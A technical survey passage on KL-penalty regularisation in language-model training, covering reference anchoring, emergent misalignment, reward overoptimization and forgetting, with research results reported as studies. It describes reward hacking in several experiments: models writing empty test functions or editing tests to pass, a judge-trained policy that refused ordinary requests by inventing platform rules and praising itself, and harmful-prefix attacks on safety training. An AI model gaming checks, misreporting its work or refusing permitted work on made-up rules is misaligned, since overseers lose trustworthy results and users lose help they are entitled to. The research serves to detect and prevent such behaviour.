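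How much this matters depends on the agent's total budget. If the extra description took 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of code, the switch could use up to 693 nats of that budget. A short chat would allow far less, but an agent with an average allowance of 0.01 nats per token would accumulate that much in about 69,000 tokens.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a chat. The unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the anchor. The agent earned more reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. The researchers couldn't find a fixed penalty weight that worked, because the agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a high-scoring strategy or never learned such a strategy. Instead, they capped the total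 KL divergence of each 256-token episode at 10 or 20 nats.

With 20 nats of divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student tends to stay silent when the teacher does, and an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several blank turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. With 10 nats, the agents did the same less consistently.

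GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose the unmodified model's teaching over that of agents with a 10-nat divergence budget 84.7% of the time, and over that of agents with a 20-nat budget 88.7% of the time. There were three agents per budget, after the researchers discarded a 10-nat agent that had learned too little. With the same total budget, agents were silent at least as often in longer episodes as in shorter ones, even though the divergence per token was lower.

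Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teaching conversation in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. They conclude that the agent is probably more than 10 nats from real teachers while within 10 nats of Mixtral. Their inference requires the agent to be repeatedly silent in nearly every episode. If it were silent in only half of them, the two-outcome formula from the previous section would guarantee a divergence from real teachers of only 4.3 nats.

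Mixtral may continue a silence because that accurately predicts the general text it learned from, rather than because it is uncertain about teachers. That text probably includes broken transcripts and long runs of blank lines. Both explanations count against using a pretrained model as the anchor for a teacher. The experiment also leaves the third step of the argument untested, as the researchers acknowledge, because earning a high reward is not what makes silence simple.

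### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps every explanation that is still plausible enough and assigns each act the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose three explanations remain, and they assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to swerving and 0.8, 0.9 and 1 to braking. An equal average would assign 0.1 to swerving. The pessimistic imitator assigns 0 to swerving and 0.8 to braking. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that it requests help from a person.

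If the true explanation is among those kept, the imitator's pessimistic probability for an act is never higher than the person's own. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is then also within b nats of the person, and it never takes an act the person would never take. To keep the true explanation with probability at least 1 − δ, the designer must set the plausibility cut-off below δ times that explanation's prior weight, but nobody knows that weight in practice.

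The requests for help become rarer but may never stop. The theory guarantees that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum. A probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this and still produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

Nobody can compute this imitator exactly. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several models, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

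*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related, practical method. The method draws a response from one of k models at random and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all k. With three models and s = 2, it never accepts a response that only one model could produce. After a fixed number of rejections, it gives no answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) points out that the method assumes more safe models than unsafe ones, and finds that the method becomes much weaker if an attacker controls the unsafe ones.

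*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can approach a mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. The agent asks when a situation is unlike those it has seen, so the proof needs a measure of similarity and assumes that knowledge transfers between similar situations. Learning can be extremely slow. If ten numbers describe a situation, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about 4 million times as many steps.

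Commenters on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* raised a different objection, that staying close to people stops working once an AI has to do something they can't. A person can reward a cure for malaria without being able to develop one. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method could limit superhuman performance. Another commenter suggested penalising unusual behaviour at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. The silent teacher would look very odd in a summary, but nobody in the discussion had tested the idea.

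### Anchoring to a safety-trained model

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty towards the original safety-trained model prevents this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, and set the penalty weight to 0.1. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

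| Training data | Unrelated questions, no penalty | Unrelated questions, penalty | Same subject, no penalty | Same subject, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the misalignment on unrelated questions, although the researchers computed it only on the fine-tuning examples. The last two columns show how well the model learned what its training data taught, and the penalty blocked between a third and two thirds of that learning. The data taught harmful behavior here, but a company that sells fine-tuning wants its customers' training to work.

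The penalty's effect on legitimate learning depended on the task. In one test, the arithmetic symbols swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 30% to 38% on the three altered versions, while penalised fine-tuning scored 0% to 1%. But on questions in Faroese, which the original model could not answer at all, the penalised model scored 44.6% and the ordinary one 41.6%. This is probably because the reference model gives high probability to answers that use the plus sign's usual meaning, so learning a new meaning incurs a large penalty. It does not strongly favour any wrong answers in Faroese, so learning the right ones incurs a smaller penalty.

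Kaczér and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model on school mathematics. It solved 66% of problems before training and 91% after training without a penalty. With the penalty, it solved 88% at β = 0.1, 78% at β = 0.3, and 61% at β = 1, which is lower than before training.

Kaczér and colleagues prefer to mix in safety examples to which a misaligned model assigns much lower probability than an aligned model does. When these examples made up 5% of the 7B model's added training data, misalignment on unrelated questions fell to between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the model still learned the subject. But 11% to 15% of its answers to those questions were incoherent, compared with about 2% or less under the penalty. On the 32B model, the penalty performed better than the 5% mix on three of the four datasets. Most of these scores come from single runs, so the ranking of the methods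 is less certain than the large drop in misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that misalignment returned after a little further training without the penalty.

### Protecting the first tokens

If safety training sits mainly in the first few tokens, a designer can hold those in place and leave the rest free. Qi and colleagues did this by reducing how much the model learns from a token once its probability has risen above the safety-trained model's. The learning signal for the token is multiplied by

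2 / (1 + rˢ)

where r is the token's density ratio and s is the strength of the constraint. They set s to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token has become ten times likelier than under the reference, the factor is 0.02 at s = 2 and 0.89 at s = 0.1, so learning almost stops in the protected positions and continues nearly unhindered elsewhere.

| Fine-tuning data for Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
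|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Examples of absolute obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Summarising chats | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint reduced performance only slightly except in mathematics, where it removed about a quarter of the improvement from fine-tuning, though Gemma had no noticeable loss there. It suits companies that run the fine-tuning for their customers, since anyone who has a model's weights can train without it.

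The constraint preserves shallow safety training but doesn't deepen it, so a model can still produce harmful answers when someone else writes the start of its reply. Qi and colleagues addressed this problem separately by training Llama on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. The rate of harmful completions fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when five harmful tokens were already written, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when 40 were. A model with this training would be a better reference, because the constraint would keep penalizing a policy for continuing a harmful answer.

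*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) chooses which tokens to protect by their content instead of their position. It compares a safety-trained model with its pretrained version on harmful questions, finds the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most, and constrains those during fine-tuning.

### Staying close to human drivers

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) anchored simulated cars to a model of human driving. They built the model by training a network to copy the actions in 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a policy to reach its destination among copies of itself, with a small penalty for diverging from the human model. The table shows how each policy did when it drove one car among recorded human traffic in unfamiliar scenes.

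| Policy | Reached goal | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human model alone | 44% | 19% | 14% |
| Reinforcement learning, no anchor | 67% | 7% | 27% |
| Reinforcement learning, anchored | 76% | 9% | 15% |

Anchoring to the human model nearly halved collisions, even though that model drove poorly. (The paper's headline success rate of 93% comes from training scenes in which every car used the same policy.) Some of the anchor's faults carried over to the learned policy, which left the road more often as the penalty increased. The recorded actions often took cars off the road when replayed, because of noise in the data.

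The human model matched 97% to 99% of the recorded actions in its training data but failed to reach its goal more than half the time. Small errors probably accumulated, as they do in robots that imitate demonstrations. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes this as a limitation of all forms of imitation learning. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that an imitator's error can be exponentially larger in use than in training, even in stable systems.

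*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with over 100 times as much simulated practice and varied the amount of human driving data used to train the anchor.

| Human driving behind the anchor | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
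| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of data was enough for most of the benefit, but the 10-minute anchor increased total collisions. Crashes were also milder with anchoring. The car's speed changed by more than 15 mph in 23.3% of the unanchored policy's 213 at-fault collisions, compared with 2.0% of an anchored policy's 62. The anchored cars took about 6.4 seconds per trip instead of 3.8. Their at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% in the 200 hardest scenes. All these tests used simulated or recorded traffic, and recorded drivers can't react to the car.

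Both driving studies use the reversed KL divergence, as does GRPO's usual penalty. It suits conventions such as keeping a distance, but it penalizes acts that people almost never take only weakly. Suppose a policy takes an act 5% of the time that the human model takes one time in a million, and otherwise drives like the human model. The reversed divergence is then 0.05 nats, compared with 0.49 in the usual direction.

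*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used the usual direction with a much larger human model and also rewarded actions that were likely under that model. The resulting policy scored 0.741 on a benchmark of realistic driving, compared with 0.710 without an anchor and 0.766 for the human model. Because the anchor, the reward and the direction all changed together, the results don't show how much the direction contributed.

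### Checks to run on a reference

1. Estimate p, the reference's own rate of each bad event, because the rare-event bounds start from it.
2. Let the reference act alone for complete episodes. Accuracy on recorded data would have made the human driving model look almost perfect.
3. Start it in the middle of a failure, for example with 5, 20 and 40 tokens of a harmful answer already written, or with a robot slightly off course. A reference that can't recover offers little protection once a policy has paid to get there.
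4. Calculate the cost of simple bad behaviour, such as silence, repetition or copying the prompt. If the reference does it in a fraction p of episodes, a policy can do it every time for −ln p nats. At one episode in 22,000, a budget of 10 nats is enough.
5. Calculate the cost of the behaviour you want in the same way, using correct answers to the new task. If the reference confidently contradicts them, as with the exchanged arithmetic symbols, the penalty may prevent learning altogether.
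6. Train a second reference on different data and look for situations where the two disagree. Check there, too, that neither has the very small spread that destabilised training in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*.
7. Fine-tune a copy on deliberately bad examples with the penalty in place, test it on unrelated questions, then train it briefly without the penalty and test it again. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activations before such training partly predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards, which could help in choosing the test questions.

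## Measuring how far training drifts and whether the penalty prevents reward hacking

Checks on the reference show what a policy close to it could do. To find out what training has actually done, a developer has to measure the trained model, ideally at several checkpoints, because quality can start to fall while the training score is still rising. One procedure is:

1. Collect prompts that resemble those the model will meet in use but that played no part in training. Sample responses from the trained model with the same settings as in use.
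2. For each response, add up the log-ratio ln(π/π_ref) over all its tokens. The average of these totals estimates the KL divergence of complete responses.
3. Sort the responses by their totals and read the highest ones, which training has made much more likely. Then sample from the reference model and look for responses that training has made much less likely.
4. Score both models' responses with the proxy reward and with an independent judge.
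5. Read a random sample too. Note any behaviour that seems new, and count how often each model shows it.

| Measurement | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | The total amount of change | Whether the change is good, and most rare exploits |
| Largest density ratios | Single responses that have become much more likely | Exploits too rare to appear in the sample |
| Proxy reward against a judge | Gains in score without gains in quality | Errors that the judge shares with the proxy |
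| Reading responses | Behaviour nobody thought to test for | Rare behaviour, and flaws that readers can't see |

In the earlier example, a model learned to open every response with a greeting, which added 2.3 nats to the KL divergence. Suppose it also exploits the reward in 1% of responses, up from one in a million. The exploit adds only 0.08 nats, too little to detect from the average. The log-ratios of individual responses are more useful, because the exploit adds 9.2 to a response's log-ratio and the greeting adds 2.3. A sample of 300 responses has a 95% chance of containing at least one exploit.

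Exploits are harder to detect in long responses. If ordinary changes in wording move each token's log-ratio by about 0.2 in either direction, the total over 1,000 tokens varies by about 6 nats, and an exploit with a log-ratio of 9.2 nats no longer stands out. It helps to check short passages for large log-ratios as well as whole responses.

A policy can also fool the judge in step 4. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model to score well with a 4-billion-parameter judge, then checked the results with a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. Both judges' scores rose to high levels. In the roughly 100 responses the researchers read, the model consistently refused ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. It invented a platform rule that forbade the request and added a note praising its own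 refusal. The larger judge was not fully independent, because the small one had learned from its scores and reasoning. But GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

A program that can compute the true outcome is a better check than any judge. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a number puzzle in one file and a test of the solution in another, and lets the model edit both. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, and the true reward depends on whether the arithmetic solves the original puzzle. A response that earns the proxy reward but not the true reward is reward hacking, so a program can count the cases exactly.

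### True quality rises, then falls

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every checkpoint, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, then optimised language models against the proxies with PPO or best-of-n.

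The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. With d = √KL, two formulas fit the gold score, measured from the starting model:

best-of-n: gold score = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d·(a − b·ln d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

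Setting the derivative of the gold score to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.4, the reinforcement learning peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The gold score there is b·d, or about 1.8.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score at a = 1, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
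| 5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.8 |
| 200 | −0.8 |

The curve is flat near its peak, with the score within 5% of the maximum anywhere from 10 to 35 nats. But where it peaks depends strongly on the coefficients. If b were 0.5, the peak would move from 20 nats to 7.4, and a model trained to 20 nats would score 1.1 rather than the maximum of 1.4. A divergence target that worked with one reward model can therefore be too loose for another.

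Larger proxies had a smaller b, so policies could be optimised further against them before the gold score fell. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

As the discussion of light tails showed, independent bell-shaped noise in the proxy only shrinks the gain, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the proxy's training data, but a policy can keep lengthening them after the extra length stops helping.

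Gao and colleagues trained most of their models without a KL penalty. When they added one at several weights, a stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping earlier would have done. At a given divergence, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score, which widened the gap between the two. They warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings.

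On this evidence, a penalty can prevent reward hacking if it stops the model before an independent judge's score peaks. A developer can also prevent it by tracking that score and keeping the best checkpoint. The penalty's weight doesn't indicate where the peak is.

The results also show that KL divergence is a limited measure. Reinforcement learning had a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a value that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

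Methods that learn directly from preferences, without training a reward model, also overoptimize, and the formula for reinforcement learning fits them too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

### How much divergence the preference data can support

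Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average true reward can rise by at most

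σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The K term is the limit σ·√(2·KL) from the discussion of heavy tails. The other term arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest.

If p is 0.01, 300,000 comparisons support a budget of about 8.7 nats and ten times as many support 11, so collecting far more data justifies only slightly more divergence. Nobody knows p for a real model, so the formula is better for judging how a budget should grow than for setting one. The theorem also gives only an upper bound, so it allows for a plateau beyond the budget but does not predict the fall that Gao and colleagues saw.

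In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. When the labels contained no noise, the best achievable gold score grew in proportion to √(ln M), as predicted, with a fit of 97% to 99%. For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fitted almost equally well, so the exact square-root form is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. The experiments selected or reweighted stored responses, and reinforcement learning might need a larger divergence for the same gain.

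### Two tests of the penalty with opposite results

Two studies from 2026 tested the penalty on current models and reached opposite results.

In March, Liu, Yu and colleagues (not the group that compared KL estimators) published a test on open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, scoring responses from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores. They then trained language models with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps to maximize the smaller judges' scores. When those judges gave a score without reasoning first, every model ended up severely reward hacking, with its score from the training judge approaching the maximum while its gold score fell. Larger judges delayed the reward hacking but did not prevent it.

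The penalty test used the largest of these judges, with 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B as the policy. It covered penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty. The reward hacking was similar in every case.

This judge agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter judge that did reason first (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet policies trained with the reasoning judge kept earning higher scores from the gold judge, even if they did so by deceiving it. Agreement on a fixed set of responses is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will hold up once a policy is optimising against it.

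In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems that had a known loophole. The model received full reward if its solution passed the real tests, or if it wrote its own test function and that function, even an empty one, ran without an error. They counted a response as an exploit if it contained its own test function that ran without an error and the solution was wrong. They trained for 200 updates, repeated each method three times, and tested on 150 new problems.

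The ordinary KL penalty, at a weight of 0.05, eliminated the exploit. It also eliminated most of the improvement, leaving accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model under all four system prompts they tested. (A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the user's message.)

| Training | Exploit rate, training prompt | Accuracy, training prompt | Accuracy, average of four prompts |
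|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 38.0% | 39.5% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 49.8% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| GRPO, ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 40.7% | 40.3% |
| GRPO, persona-preserving penalty | 0.2% | 44.2% | 44.2% |

Without a penalty, about 95% of responses under the training prompt earned full reward, roughly half of them through the exploit. Accuracy still improved, so a developer who looked only at correct solutions would have thought the training run was successful.

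The last row shows Zhao and colleagues' alternative. They suspected that a model has a default persona, its usual manner without a system prompt, which also influences its behaviour under other prompts. Their method therefore trains the model under one prompt, here describing an expert programmer, but penalises KL divergence only on responses written without a system prompt. The model can change under the training prompt as long as its default behaviour stays the same.

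The differences in accuracy are less certain than those in the exploit rate. Under the training prompt, accuracy with no penalty and with the ordinary penalty differed by 4.7 points, or about 7 problems out of 150, while the unpenalised runs varied by 6.3 points. By contrast, the persona-preserving penalty kept the exploit rate at or below 0.7% at weights from 0.01 to 1, except when the test prompt told the model to use the loophole. At the highest weights, it also reduced accuracy.

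### Why one penalty worked and the other did not

Both studies used GRPO, and both tried a weight of 0.05, so the weight alone does not explain the difference.

The penalty in the programming study also didn't remove the incentive to use the exploit. On a problem the model can't solve, the exploit earns 3 points more than an honest failure. At β = 0.05, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the exploit's odds by e^(3/0.05), or about 10²⁶. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of responses, but even an advantage of 1 after rescaling would multiply the odds by e^20, or nearly 500 million. A policy trained to the optimum would almost certainly use the exploit.

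More probably, the penalty prevented the model from discovering the exploit within 200 updates. The untrained model never used the exploit in testing, and a partial exploit earned no extra reward. The model therefore had to produce a complete one by chance before training could reinforce it, as with the film quotation in Clay and colleagues' experiment. The penalty made this much less likely by keeping the model close to its original behaviour. It would also have slowed the learning of correct solutions, which fits the small gain in accuracy.

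Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own method, and another of their experiments supports it. They trained the model on demonstrations of cheating, so it did not have to discover how to cheat. The persona-preserving penalty reduced cheating under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but the model still cheated 74.2% of the time under the training prompt.

Liu, Yu and colleagues' policy could increase its reward without finding one particular trick. The reward was the judge's average predicted score, which can rise by a fraction of a point, so any small change that exploited the judge's errors raised it immediately. Training also ran for up to six times as many updates. Even at the strongest penalty weight, 0.1, an advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds by e^10, or about 22,000, at the optimum. All the penalties they tried were probably too weak to matter much by the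 end of training. Each run's KL divergence would help test this, but the sweep's results include only the judges' scores.

If this explanation is right, the zero in the programming study could disappear with longer training, or with a starting model that already cheats occasionally. Khalifa and colleagues' experiments show how much the starting model matters, although they did not vary a KL penalty. They trained eight models on the number puzzles with GRPO, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in about 1.2% of them without being asked to, and repeated the training. After this, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80% to 90% of cases at their peak during training, and in over 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B still almost never cheated.

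A KL penalty would help little after such fine-tuning if the reference were the fine-tuned model. If that reference cheated 1.2% of the time, a policy that always cheated could diverge from it by as little as 4.4 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty would be 0.22, while a successful cheat earns a reward of 1. When Khalifa and colleagues instead removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried.

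The behavior also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% in the original model to 38%. Step 1 of the measurement procedure should therefore include prompts outside the training task.

### How far training on checkable tasks moves a model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers affects a model's other skills. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained some models with GRPO, using a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, and others with supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

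The models trained by reinforcement learning improved at the new task, while their scores on unrelated tests barely changed. The fine-tuned models reached similar scores on the new task but lost older skills, most sharply after training on mathematics.

Under both methods, the KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model would forget. A quadratic curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. A developer can get a rough warning of forgetting without testing every old skill. Shenfeld and colleagues use the reversed divergence, which suits forgetting because it grows when a model stops producing responses it used to produce. The second half of step 3 is a check for the same change.

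They attribute the difference to the source of the training data. Reinforcement learning reinforces responses that the model already gives, while fine-tuning pulls it towards whatever the examples contain. The image experiment tested this on a task with many equally correct answers, where any even number was correct for a picture of an even digit. The researchers calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original network's own outputs and fine-tuned on those. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so forgetting depended on how far the model moved, not on which algorithm was used.

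The result fits Kaczér and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty calculated only on the fine-tuning examples prevented most misbehaviour on unrelated questions. But Shenfeld and colleagues tested general skills such as following instructions and writing code, so their results do not show that refusals and other safety behaviour survive equally well.

Training that stays so close to the original model may also add few new abilities. Base models often catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts at each question. Several researchers, including Yue and colleagues (2025), interpret this as a sign that training mostly makes existing solutions more reliable. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models question by question, recording whether each model got at least one correct answer in hundreds or thousands of attempts.

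| Trained model | Both versions solved | Only the trained version | Only the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Even two identical models would differ on some questions, because a rare success can appear in one sample and not in another. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses. ProRL's imbalance is far too large to be due to chance, while Phi4's and OLMo's could be. Not all the training included a penalty, but ProRL's did, with the reference replaced from time to time.

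These losses came with large practical gains. On a set of hard graph-colouring problems, ProRL solved 96% at the first attempt and its base model solved 12%, although both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. Most users want one correct answer, so this improvement is valuable even if the original model could eventually produce the same answers. Training can make a rare exploit routine in the same way, so a model that gains no new abilities can still learn to hack its reward.

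On some tasks, the loss of variety hurt performance when the model was allowed many attempts. In a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL's success rate at the first attempt was 28%, against 4% for its base model. With 1,024 attempts, the base model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%. However, an earlier version of ProRL kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle at every number of attempts tested.

A developer who monitors only how uncertain the model is about each token could miss this narrowing. Wu and colleagues found that in some of the trained models, this uncertainty increased on average while the final answers became less varied. Counting distinct final answers over many attempts is a more direct check.

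Supervised fine-tuning had the opposite effect in a comparison that used the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same mathematics data. It kept or increased the number of solvable questions on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On the Minerva test, reinforcement learning scored higher on the first attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but fine-tuning scored higher after 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%). Outside examples can show a model solutions it would almost never find by itself, but learning from them can also move the model further from its starting point. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, models that moved further forgot more of what they could already do.

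## Setting, loosening or replacing the KL penalty

A developer has to choose the penalty weight β before training, when there is no trained model to measure. A low β lets the model exploit errors in the reward, and a high one stops it from learning much. The performance lost to a high β has a simple upper limit.

Write J(π) for the average reward of a policy π, π_best for the policy with the highest average reward, and π* for the policy that maximises J(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref). On the penalised objective, π* does at least as well as π_best:

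J(π*) − β·KL(π*‖π_ref) ≥ J(π_best) − β·KL(π_best‖π_ref)

The divergence of π* can't be negative, so rearranging gives

J(π_best) − J(π*) ≤ β·KL(π_best‖π_ref)

If the best reply has probability 0.01 under the reference model, a policy that always gives that reply has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the reference model. At β = 0.1, the penalty therefore lowers the reward by at most 0.46.

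The actual loss is often much smaller than the limit. If the best reply scores 1 and all others score 0, π* gives the best reply 99.6% of the time and loses less than 0.005. The loss peaks at 0.26, when the best reply scores 0.36 more than the rest. The loss can be much larger when the reference rarely gives the best reply. If it does so once in a million times, the limit is 1.4, more than the whole range of the reward, and π* gives that reply only 2% of the time.

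In tasks with many steps, the reward lost to the penalty adds up. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives an upper limit of β·H·ln A on this loss when the reference chooses all actions equally often, where H is the effective number of steps and A is the number of actions. With 20 steps, 10 actions and β = 0.1, the penalty can reduce the total reward by up to 4.6 out of a maximum of 20.

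### What the lost reward buys

In return, the model needs less data. A policy's shortfall on the penalised objective is β times its KL divergence from π*, so small estimation errors lower the objective only slightly. This follows from the identity behind the formula for π*, which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses.

Suppose reply A is worth 0.01 more than reply B, the reference policy gives both equally often, and a noisy estimate rates B 0.01 higher instead. Without a penalty, the learned policy always gives B, a shortfall of 0.01. With β = 0.1, a policy based on the true difference gives A 52.5% of the time and one based on the estimate gives A 47.5% of the time, a shortfall of 0.0005. If the true and estimated differences were both half as large, the shortfall would halve without the penalty but fall to a quarter with it. Estimation errors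 shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so the shortfall with the penalty shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in tasks with one decision per prompt, a learner needs samples in proportion to 1/(βε) to get within a small distance ε of the penalised optimum, where β is the weight of the penalty. Without a penalty, the number grows as 1/ε². At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these terms are 1,000 and 10,000, each multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the reward.

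Their method requires a reference that covers the possible responses well. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, remove this requirement and measure the total shortfall during learning. This shortfall grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, rather than with the square root as in earlier results. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies the square root by 10 but the logarithm by only 1.5. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows that the shortfall grows with the square root again if the penalty is weak.

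For tasks with many steps, Liu proves that the number of samples needed to reach accuracy ε grows with H³/(ε·max(ε, β)), and that no method can do better except when ε is large. The penalty therefore reduces the number of samples by a factor of β/ε, but only when ε is smaller than β.

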